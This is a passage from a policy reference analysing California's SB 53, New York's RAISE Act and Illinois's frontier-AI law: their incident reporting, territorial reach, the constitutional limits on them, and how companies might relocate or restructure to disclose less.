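The summary may also not show whether companies reported on time. SB 53 requires the form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, which starts the 15-day reporting period. If Cal OES received a report in September about a June incident, it could not tell from those dates alone whether the report was late.

The November Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote says that California must also decide early how to triage incident information, and will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wider but lighter duty. Developers would report unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, often in periodic or combined reports, and officials could request more information if needed.

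Developers could also keep a log of borderline cases, recording each event they considered reporting, when they learned of it and why they decided against reporting it. An auditor could compare a sample with the companies' internal records. If one company repeatedly chose not to report events similar to those that others reported, or took much longer to decide about events that probably had to be reported, officials would have evidence of avoidance that current reports cannot provide.

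## Moving out of state and the reach of state law

A developer that objects to California's disclosure rules could leave the state, but SB 53 applies to any company that trains a frontier model, wherever it is located. Moving could still make it harder for the state to bring a case in court, and it could weaken protection for employees who report dangers.

### The connection each law requires

Lawyers use the word nexus for the connection that lets a state regulate a company or its conduct. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, has no nexus clause. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model anywhere, and it deploys the model by making it available to a third party anywhere. Read literally, the law would require a lab in Ohio with no customers or employees in California to report its incidents to the state.

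A court would probably read it more narrowly. California courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, even though their employer was Californian. In an SB 53 case, a court might look at where the company decided not to publish or report. For a lab run from San Francisco, that would be California, even if all its chips were in Texas.

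New York's scope clause, in the amendment bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), applies to individual models rather than whole companies. If a lab sells one frontier model in Manhattan and uses another only at its offices in Tennessee, the law covers the first but not the second, provided that nobody in New York helps to build or run the second. The clause is still broad because it includes the words "in whole or in part", so one engineer working on the second model from Brooklyn might be enough to bring it under the law. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright said that the same phrase in the earlier version of the Act cast a wide jurisdictional net, according to PYMNTS.

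Illinois mixes the two approaches. In the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, only the disclosure statement requirement is limited to developing, deploying or operating a model "in this State". The requirements for the framework, incident reports and annual audit have no such limit, but Illinois courts apply a presumption like California's and might read one into them.

### Moving one part of the company at a time

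Changing the place of incorporation does not change a developer's obligations under any of the three laws. SB 53 applies to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both are Delaware corporations. The law of the state of incorporation mainly governs relations between a company's directors and its shareholders.

Moving data centres out of California doesn't help a developer avoid SB 53 either, since the law counts computing operations wherever the chips are. Location can matter in New York, where training a model in a Buffalo data centre would mean developing it partly in the state. Moving that training run to Ohio would remove this connection to the state, but a single New York customer would create another.

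Moving a company's headquarters out of California does not change any of its duties under the text of SB 53. It does weaken the state's position in court, because the managers who decide what to publish would no longer be in California and the company would no longer be open to every kind of lawsuit there.

Moving staff could have the largest practical effect. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and doesn't specify where they must work. Some of its wording favours a broad reading. Employers must notify covered employees who work remotely of their rights, and an employee can seek an injunction in any county where the company does business. But the presumption against applying California law outside the state would count against someone who lived and worked in Memphis, and California courts have generally applied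 the state's employment statutes to people who work mainly in California or are based there.

That employee would have much less legal protection. Tennessee's general whistleblower statute bars employers from firing people solely for refusing to take part in illegal activities or to keep quiet about them. It defines illegal activities as breaches of Tennessee or federal law, so it probably wouldn't protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53. It also wouldn't protect someone who reported something dangerous but lawful.

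New York law would not fully replace the protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has no whistleblower section. The state's general labour law does cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety. Illinois has a whistleblower section for AI safety staff, which also does not specify a place of work.

A lab could therefore keep its Californian customers and headquarters but move a thirty-person safety team to Tennessee, where they would have less protection if they reported a problem. The lab would still have to give California every document the law requires. But officials often depend on employees to learn about models that a company uses only internally, so they could lose more information from this small move than from a move of the headquarters.

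### Whether a California court can hear the case

Even if SB 53 covers a company, the Attorney General can enforce it only in a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the company. Courts in the states where a company is incorporated or headquartered can hear almost any claim against it. Elsewhere, the claim must arise from or relate to the company's own dealings with the state.

The US Supreme Court read "relate to" broadly in *Ford v. Montana* (2021), which arose from accidents in Montana and Minnesota involving used Ford cars. Ford argued that courts in those states lacked jurisdiction because it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. The Court let the lawsuits proceed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. An AI developer that sold a model to Californians would have similar trouble arguing that training the model in Tennessee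 kept it out of California's courts.

Online sales also complicate jurisdiction because a website is available everywhere. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian who had bought clothes on his phone sued Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, for allegedly installing tracking software and collecting his data. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this defence and dropped its earlier requirement that a company single out California. A developer that knowingly serves customers in all fifty states can't avoid jurisdiction by showing that it treats them all the same.

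A company's headquarters matter more when a claim has little to do with sales. In November 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the lawsuit against OpenAI over how it had developed and tested its models. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's courts clearly have jurisdiction. If OpenAI had moved to Texas and run the tests there, it could have argued that an attack on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, had no real connection with the subscriptions it sold to Californians. The state could reply that the tests endangered Californians too, but the state would have had to win that argument before the court reached the merits.

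### Regulating training in another state

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The best argument against SB 53 concerns a lab that trains a frontier model in Tennessee, lets only its Tennessee staff use it and sells nothing in California. Under the statute's text, if the lab's affiliates earn enough, it must still publish a safety framework and send California summaries of its internal risk assessments. California would be regulating an activity that takes place entirely in another state. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required royalties on art sales in other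 states if the seller lived in California. The lab has even less connection to California than those sellers did.

The reply relies on *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. The state imports almost all of its pork, so the cost of complying fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. Companies that choose to sell in several states normally have to follow the laws of each.

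SB 53 is less demanding than the pork law in one respect, because it requires developers to produce documents and follow the safety procedures they write, but does not prescribe how they train a model. But the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 applies even to developers that sell nothing there. *Ross* therefore gives California much stronger support for regulating developers with Californian customers than for regulating the lab in Tennessee. California could add, correctly, that a model running in Memphis might attack a hospital in Fresno, but the same reasoning would let every state regulate every frontier lab in the country.

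Under the Pike test, courts also ask whether a law's burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A developer would struggle to show an excessive burden while the three states require nearly the same documents, because one framework can serve all three. Illinois's audit requirement would be easier to attack, since it costs more to meet and, under the engrossed text, applies even to a developer with no business in Illinois.

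New York's RAISE Act is less vulnerable to a challenge of this kind, and MultiState suggests that its scope clause could help it survive one. California could add a similar clause limiting its law to models that a company develops, uses or offers in the state. California would then give up its claim to regulate internal models elsewhere, but it might well lose that claim in court anyway.

### A developer in Nevada and Tennessee

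Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, now earns $2 billion a year, all in the United States, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It incorporates in Nevada, puts its headquarters in Reno, trains its models in Memphis and sells subscriptions to Californians online.

Tarn is a large frontier developer, so all of SB 53's duties apply to it. If Tarn releases a model without a transparency report, the Attorney General can sue in California, because the claim concerns a product that Tarn sells there. *Ross* makes a Commerce Clause defence unlikely to succeed. Tarn's move helps only if the dispute concerns a second model that Tarn uses only internally in Memphis. Tarn could then argue that the missing internal-use summaries are unrelated to its Californian sales.

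If Tarn blocks Californian users, its duties under the text of SB 53 don't change, because a customer in Arizona is also a third party. But Tarn will have removed the connection to California that supported both jurisdiction and the state's answer to a Commerce Clause challenge, so it will have a good defence.

The defence would be expensive. The Census Bureau's 2024 estimates put 39.4 million of about 340 million Americans in California, or 11.6%. By the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures, the state produced $4.1 trillion of the country's $29.2 trillion in output that year, or 14%. If Tarn's sales follow either pattern, it would lose:

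- 0.116 × $2 billion ≈ $230 million a year, by population
- 0.14 × $2 billion = $280 million a year, by output

Both figures are probably too low for a company that sells to other technology firms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the companies that received the other half are likely customers for an AI model.

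Leaving only California would also save Tarn very little work, because New York and Illinois would still require almost the same documents. To escape all three laws, Tarn would have to block states with about 21% of the country's population and 26% of its economic output.

| Tarn's arrangement | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois's main duties | Revenue lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nationwide | Applies | Applies | Apply | None |
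| Blocks California | Applies on its text, with a good defence | Applies | Apply | $230–280 million |
| Blocks all three states, with no staff or servers there | Applies on its text, with a good defence | Does not apply | Apply on their text, with a good defence | $420–520 million |
| Uses the model only in Tennessee and sells nothing | Applies on its text, with the best defence | Does not apply | Apply on their text, with the best defence | All of it |

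The loss from blocking California alone is more than 200 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The block might also fail, because a Californian could connect through a server in Nevada, or a software company in Texas could build Tarn's model into a product and sell it in Los Angeles. If Tarn knew about such sales and profited from them, its defence would weaken.

Tarn's figures support Davis Wright Tremaine's view of the three laws as a national standard, at least for a company with a broad customer base. The figures don't apply to a lab with no customers, which has no revenue to lose, or to one with a single large client in Virginia.

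### Foreign developers and open weights

A foreign lab can supply a model to Californians without an office, a server or a paying customer in the United States by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download and run. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53.

It is less clear whether a California court would have jurisdiction. Shopify knowingly dealt with a Californian's device and allegedly gathered data from it for profit. A lab in Hangzhou that uploads a file to a public website may not know who downloads it and may earn nothing from the downloads. If the lab also sells access through its own online service and bills Californian companies, its position is much closer to Shopify's.

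Even if California won a judgment, it might never collect the penalty. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another country's civil penalties, so the Attorney General would need to find assets in the United States. Alibaba would have reason to take a judgment seriously because it has American subsidiaries and a New York stock listing, but a lab with neither could ignore it. SB 53 also gives officials no power to block downloads, and thousands of people could have copies of the model by the time a case ended.

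California can't fill the gap by regulating whoever distributes the model. An American cloud company that offers a foreign lab's frontier model to Californians did not train the model, so it doesn't have to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that brings a model into the EU can be responsible as its provider if the original developer excluded the model from the EU market.

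This is mostly a future problem. All the models that CSIS and Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations came from American developers, although their lists may omit newer Chinese models. A Chinese lab that happens to be outside California's practical reach is not engaging in arbitrage, because it has not rearranged its operations. An American company would be engaging in arbitrage if it had a Singapore subsidiary train a model and publish the weights, then used the model at home. This plan would probably fail, because the parent would arguably have initiated the training, and California could sue it.

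Two recent rulings suggest another obstacle to pursuing foreign companies. A 2024 New York law would have made fossil fuel producers pay $75 billion towards adapting to climate change. Federal judges struck it down in August and September 2026, mainly because the Clean Air Act leaves interstate emissions to federal control. The August decision also held that recovering money from foreign producers would intrude on federal power over foreign affairs, according to Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026). The September decision treated climate change as a "uniquely international problem", according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*.

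A foreign AI lab could try the same argument, especially if the federal government were negotiating with the lab's home country about AI. The argument would be weaker against SB 53. New York had charged companies for 25 years of worldwide emissions, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to disclose safety information about its own models, and states routinely protect residents from dangerous products. Congress has also passed no AI statute that resembles the Clean Air Act.

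### The federal challenge so far

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The task force's founding memo lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the possible grounds for a lawsuit, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force did not change any developer's duties, because only a court or Congress can displace a state law.

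The closest thing to a test of territorial reach was xAI's April 2026 challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was developed or used, and that it failed the Pike test. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later but argued only that the law violated equal protection, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

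No court ruled on either argument before Colorado replaced the law in May, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. xAI's territorial argument would be stronger against SB 53, which doesn't require an effect on any resident. Its Pike argument would be weaker there, because Colorado's law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination as well as to disclose information.

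xAI has also challenged a separate California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block that law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. At a hearing on 18 November, a Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of xAI's appeal and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. A ruling for California would help to defend the kind of duty SB 53 imposes, but it might not settle how far outside the state such a duty can reach.

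As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that the task force or any developer has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A developer that moved to Tennessee now would be relying on an untested defence. The first court to consider the question might also limit SB 53 to companies that do business in California, which would leave most developers still subject to it.

### Have developers left California?

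No developer appears to have publicly cited SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law as a reason for moving. In the nearest case, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because officials might block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month, it promised to stay as part of an agreement with the state's Attorney General, who then allowed the restructuring to proceed.

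Elon Musk's companies are the most obvious candidates, because their arrangements resemble Tarn's. xAI incorporated in Nevada and built its main training site in Memphis. But it announced that site in June 2024, seven months before SB 53 was introduced, and chose it largely because an empty factory and electricity were available there. In July 2024, Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, and gave a California law about gender identity in schools as the final reason. The following month, he supported SB 1047, the stricter AI safety bill that Newsom later vetoed.

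Building data centres outside California is poor evidence of avoiding SB 53, because moving a training run out of the state does not change the developer's duties under the law. Developers also have strong reasons to build where land and electricity are cheap. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans for data centres in Texas and New York, five months after New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act. A company trying to avoid that law would be very unlikely to train models in New York.

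Investment figures do not suggest an exodus either. The report cited by the Los Angeles Times put California's share of American venture capital in 2026 at about 90%, but the newspaper also says the state attracted three times as much as all the others combined, which would be 75%. Either way, California's share was very high just after its AI law took effect. But these figures show where companies are based, not where their safety staff work or which models they keep elsewhere.

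A proposed California tax could easily confuse the evidence from 2026. The one-time tax would apply to billionaires living in the state on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, so it gave wealthy founders another reason to leave. A founder's move to Miami would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of AI regulation. It would be stronger evidence if a lab kept its executives and engineers in San Francisco but moved only the employees whom SB 53's whistleblower section protects, because lower taxes and cheaper electricity would not explain that choice.

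## New York and Illinois copy California

A developer gains little by leaving one state for another with the same law. New York and Illinois modelled their frontier AI laws on California's, so the states now differ less than they would have under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. This convergence strengthened some rules and weakened others.

### Two predictions about how rules spread

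In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from states like California to others. In the 2022 paper *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson quotes Vogel's example of car emissions. In 1970, Congress let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country. In 1990, it raised the national standards to California's level and again let California set stricter ones. By 1994, twelve eastern states had asked to adopt California's newest rules.

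New York and Illinois copied California's law, which scholars call a de jure effect. A de facto effect occurs when companies follow a strict rule everywhere because that costs less than making two versions of a product. For example, California's Proposition 65 requires warnings on products that contain certain harmful chemicals, and some manufacturers also put the warning on products they sell in other states.

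The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's version the Brussels effect. She argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread this way if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving the regulated activity, and making separate versions must be expensive for them.

The opposite prediction is a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions loosen their rules to attract companies. The standard American example is company law. A company can incorporate in any state and pays fees to the state it chooses. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Other scholars replied that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so competition between states might improve the law instead.

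States have less reason to compete this way over frontier AI. As SB 53 is written, a lab that moves from San Francisco to New York keeps all its duties under California law, so New York can't offer the lab much relief by weakening its own law.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that in such cases the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. The legislature is not legally required to pass the changes, but no legislature has broken such an agreement. Hochul has made these agreements on about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

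In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. By its terms, the original act took effect 90 days after she signed it, so it was in force for about a week before the amendment moved the effective date to January 2027.

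The table compares the bill as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with SB 53 and the amended act.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Same as California |
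| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same as California |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
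| A developer's own use of its model | Counts as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing | Doesn't count, but large developers send the state risk summaries | Same as California |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty | No such duty |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required | Required |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
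| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important provision removed was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the amended act, a large developer can find a serious risk, publish a summary of it and still release the model if the release is consistent with its own safety framework.

New York also gave up a stronger rule on internal use. Under the 2025 bill, a large developer needed a published safety protocol before its staff could use a frontier model for ordinary business. Now it can start using the model and later send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment.

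The change in the coverage tests reduced some developers' duties and increased others'. Suppose a lab with no customers spends $300 million on computing power for a frontier model. The 2025 bill would have imposed all its duties on the lab, but the amended act puts it in the lower tier. Suppose instead that Holm, the hypothetical retailer with $40 billion in revenue, trains a frontier model for $80 million. The 2025 bill would have exempted Holm, but the amended act imposes the heavier duties.

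The old cost test would also have covered fewer models as computing power became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices fell by 30%, a model would have needed more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. New York avoided this problem by adopting California's definition, but it also lost its clause on distilled models.

Another deleted provision of the 2025 bill passed a developer's duties to the buyer if the developer sold a model outright and kept no rights to it. Under the amended act, a buyer that has never trained a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer by buying one.

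New York kept its 72-hour incident deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, powers that California lacks. The office probably can't change the definition of a frontier model, but it might be able to ask large developers about the smaller models they distil.

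The amended act also improves on California's rule for federal incident reporting. If New York accepts a federal rule as a substitute for its own, developers that follow the federal rule must still send the state copies of their reports. In the same situation, California lets developers report only to the federal government.

### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois copied California's compute and revenue tests and its protection for safety staff who report dangers. It also adopted several of New York's stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline, the ownership statement and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

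The copying left some small differences. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains" a frontier model, while California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" one. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and only smaller ones afterwards could argue that it no longer qualifies in Illinois. Illinois also doesn't count sharing a model mainly for "researching" as deployment, while California's exception doesn't include that word. Neither difference looks deliberate, and a court might ignore the first.

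The main addition is the audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result.

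The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements or materially deviated from them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and a company can make its commitments easier to meet by writing them vaguely. But Illinois's audit gives the public a check that neither California nor New York provides. California removed its auditor requirement before passing SB 53, and New York's bill also required auditors when it was introduced, as MultiState reports.

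Supporters presented the Illinois law as part of a national standard built by states. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at about 40%, well above their 26% share of the country's economic output. The higher figure is possible because AI companies and their customers are unusually concentrated in California, but the lawmakers also had a reason to emphasize the law's reach.

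### Why neither label fits

In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. New York did copy California, but Vogel used the term for strict rules that lead other jurisdictions to tighten weaker ones, and New York's legislature had already passed a bill that was stricter than California's law in most respects.

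New York had no frontier AI law before December 2025, so it now regulates developers more strictly than it did. However, its law regulates large developers more lightly than the bill its legislature passed. The number of states with a frontier law has risen from one to three, but that count doesn't show what New York removed from the bill.

"Race to the bottom" is no better a description, because New York stopped at roughly California's level and kept several tougher terms, and Illinois then went further than both. There is no public sign that Hochul weakened the act to attract AI companies. Federal pressure is a more plausible influence than competition between states, since she signed eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the act as the first major state AI law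 to pass despite that order. But in her memo Hochul objected to vague duties, and nothing shows that the order changed the deal.

Companies' preference for matching rules explains the pattern better. A company that already complies with SB 53 saves money if New York requires the same documents. Weaker rules in New York would help it little, because it must still follow California's, but it has good reason to oppose stricter ones. This pressure leads states without a law to adopt California's standard and brings stricter bills down to it. The pressure has limits, since Illinois added the audit anyway.

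### Do companies publish one framework for every market?

We can't tell from the fact that New York and Illinois copied California whether companies choose to apply one standard everywhere. Even if the laws were nearly identical, a company could write a single safety framework for all four regimes or a separate one for each.

Lawyers expect companies to reuse their compliance documents across states. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for Illinois to start by reviewing the frameworks and reports they wrote for California or New York. The laws' wording makes reuse easy. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each one, which Gluck thinks may suggest slightly more practical detail. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California.

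It is too early to check whether developers' frameworks differ from state to state, because only California has required developers to publish one so far. New York's requirement starts in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send their full frameworks to the AI Office, where the public can't compare them with the Californian versions.

Companies may also divide their commitments between legally required and voluntary documents. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy separately as a voluntary policy. California can fine a large developer that breaks its legally required framework, so a company has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document. This doesn't show that Anthropic had that motive, and the public can read both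 documents.

When a company publishes a framework on its website for Californians, people in Ohio and Germany can read it too. But a company can send a confidential incident report to Illinois without sending one to California, unless California's own law requires it. The de facto effect should therefore be strong for public disclosures and weak for confidential ones.

From 2028, Illinois's audit could test whether developers vary their frameworks by state. A developer that published a shorter framework for Illinois than for California might be trying to give auditors less to examine. If it used the same framework everywhere, the audit would benefit readers in every state.

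### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined an early draft of the AI Act and predicted that parts of it would spread. They adapted Bradford's conditions to AI:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies supply much of it.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
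- Customers and companies don't leave the market when compliance raises prices or reduces quality.
- Keeping separate versions for the EU and other markets costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

The last condition depends on when the two versions have to diverge. If a rule affects how a company trains a model, offering two versions means training two models, which is expensive. A notice on a chatbot needs no new model, so a company can easily show it only to Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung still saw a modest chance that companies would show it to everyone, which is just as easy, partly because removing it elsewhere might look dishonest.

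They also identified four ways governments might copy EU law. A government might admire the rules, adopt them through international bodies, respond to companies that already follow them, or give in to trade pressure. They thought the US federal government was much less likely to copy EU law than states such as California were.

The state laws only weakly support this prediction. Like the EU's Code, they require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, but their compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Maldonado traces it to Executive Order 14110. New York's legislature also found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Both the EU and the states may have required what leading companies were already doing.

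Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, but California has turned out to be stricter about publishing safety frameworks. The training-content summary is a better example of the EU's influence. Companies must publish it for models sold in the EU, so Americans can read it too.

Josephson used Bradford's conditions to forecast the effect of a hypothetical California law requiring certain safety features in any model above a training compute threshold. He gave the law about a 20% chance of a de facto California effect. He put the chance at about 80% for rules on training data, because developers can't reliably remove Californians' data from their training sets.

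His estimate was low partly because he found no serious public interest in regulating large models. That changed quickly. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, and four jurisdictions now use such thresholds.

His other reason was technical. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a company could sell Californians a copy from below the threshold and everyone else the finished model. Suppose a lab trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and saves a copy at 9.5 × 10^25. By the scaling law used earlier in this reference, the copy's test loss would exceed the finished model's by:

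(1.5 / 0.95)^0.15 − 1 ≈ 7%

That is a noticeable loss of quality, but the copy might still sell. The plan fails under SB 53's text because the lab becomes a frontier developer when it starts the full training run, and it must publish a report when it releases the finished model in any state. It could work better under New York's law, which covers only models with a link to the state, provided nobody there helped develop or run the finished model. No developer is known to have tried this.

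Josephson's forecast is hard to evaluate. SB 53 requires disclosure rather than safety features, and by its text, it already applies outside California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three laws cover any developer whose models people can use in those states. If the law already requires a company in Texas to publish a framework, its compliance isn't evidence that companies follow California's rules voluntarily. Since 2022, the rules have spread most clearly through other states copying California's law, which he didn't try to predict.

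### "Reverse federalism" and a national rule

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". As Constantin describes it, states adopt compatible protections while Congress is deadlocked, which eventually become a national standard. OpenAI has supported the New York and Illinois laws, which go beyond SB 53 in some respects. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the strategy "seems kinda like normal federalism". He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI spoke of supporting SB 53, given its behavior during the debate over the bill.

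Copying California reduces one kind of arbitrage, because a developer can't disclose less by choosing where to sell or employ people if every state requires the same documents. But it also repeats the gaps in California's definitions. Under the original RAISE Act, a rich lab without revenue would have avoided California's heavier duties but still faced New York's. Now the revenue test exempts it from the heavier duties in all three states, so a developer gains more from a structure that avoids the shared tests.

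The draft federal Great American AI Act shares California's definition, so it would extend the gap for distilled models to the whole country. Its effect on disclosure would depend on what it required and whether it stopped states from requiring more.

If Congress required only SB 53's seven-item transparency report and a 15-day incident report, and barred states from adding anything, arbitrage between the states would end because no state could offer a lighter rule. But large developers would disclose less without having to reorganize. The public would lose the safety frameworks, risk summaries and Illinois's audits, and New York would lose its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

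The same law could increase arbitrage between the United States and the EU. A large developer saves little by keeping a model out of Europe, because it must still write a similar framework for California. If federal law removed California's requirement, the EU framework would become an extra cost that the developer could avoid by keeping the model out of Europe.

A weak federal law would do less damage if Congress set a minimum and let states go further, as it let California do with car emissions. The states' substitution clauses would also limit its effect. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

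OpenAI says it wants more than a disclosure law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for mandatory national safety standards with a way to pause development, and expects a law in early 2027. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Their position on Illinois's audit requirement will help show whether they want more than disclosure, because a federal law that copied only SB 53 and displaced the state laws would eliminate that requirement.

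## Is the risk overstated?

The disclosure laws leave developers many ways to disclose less, but there is hardly any proof that any developer has deliberately used them. Cost could explain this, since a developer has reason to restructure its business only if complying would cost more than restructuring.

| Route | What it saves | What it costs | Who could use it | What limits it | Evidence of use |
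|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep counted revenue at $500 million or less | Framework, risk summaries and fines under state law | Sales, or control of a company | Labs with rich investors and few customers | The affiliate rule | None public |
| Keep training compute under a threshold | All duties under the state frontier laws; in the EU, the presumption of systemic risk | Little if distillation works, otherwise a weaker model | Smaller developers, and companies that distil other firms' models | The states count later training; the EU can designate a model | None, but compute estimates are too rough to rule it out |
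| Keep a model out of the EU | All EU duties for that model | European sales | Companies with few European customers | A model can enter through another company's product | Dozens of delays, mostly linked to privacy law |
| Use a model only internally | The public report on that model | Sales of the model | Labs that can profit from a model without selling it | Confidential summaries to the states | None public |
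| Classify an incident as not reportable | The incident report | Almost nothing | Any frontier developer | Reports from victims and staff | Doubtful cases, but no proof of manipulation |
| Move staff or block customers | Some legal exposure, but few duties | Relocation, or up to a quarter of American sales | Labs with few or no customers | SB 53 has no geographic limit | None public |
| Comply thinly or late (not arbitrage) | Staff time and delays | Possible fines and bad publicity | Any covered developer | Fines and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | Disputed allegations against OpenAI |

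The cheapest forms of regulatory arbitrage are also the hardest for outsiders to see. Customers notice when a company withdraws a model from Europe, but only a few employees may know how the company classified an incident.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that developers will use the gaps more as their duties grow and more companies approach the thresholds. Curl, and Pistillo and Villalobos, come closest to this view, although they show how avoidance could work but don't predict how common it will be. The best argument for it is that avoidance keeps getting easier. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in 16 months, so a developer could get below the threshold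 without giving up any of today's capability.

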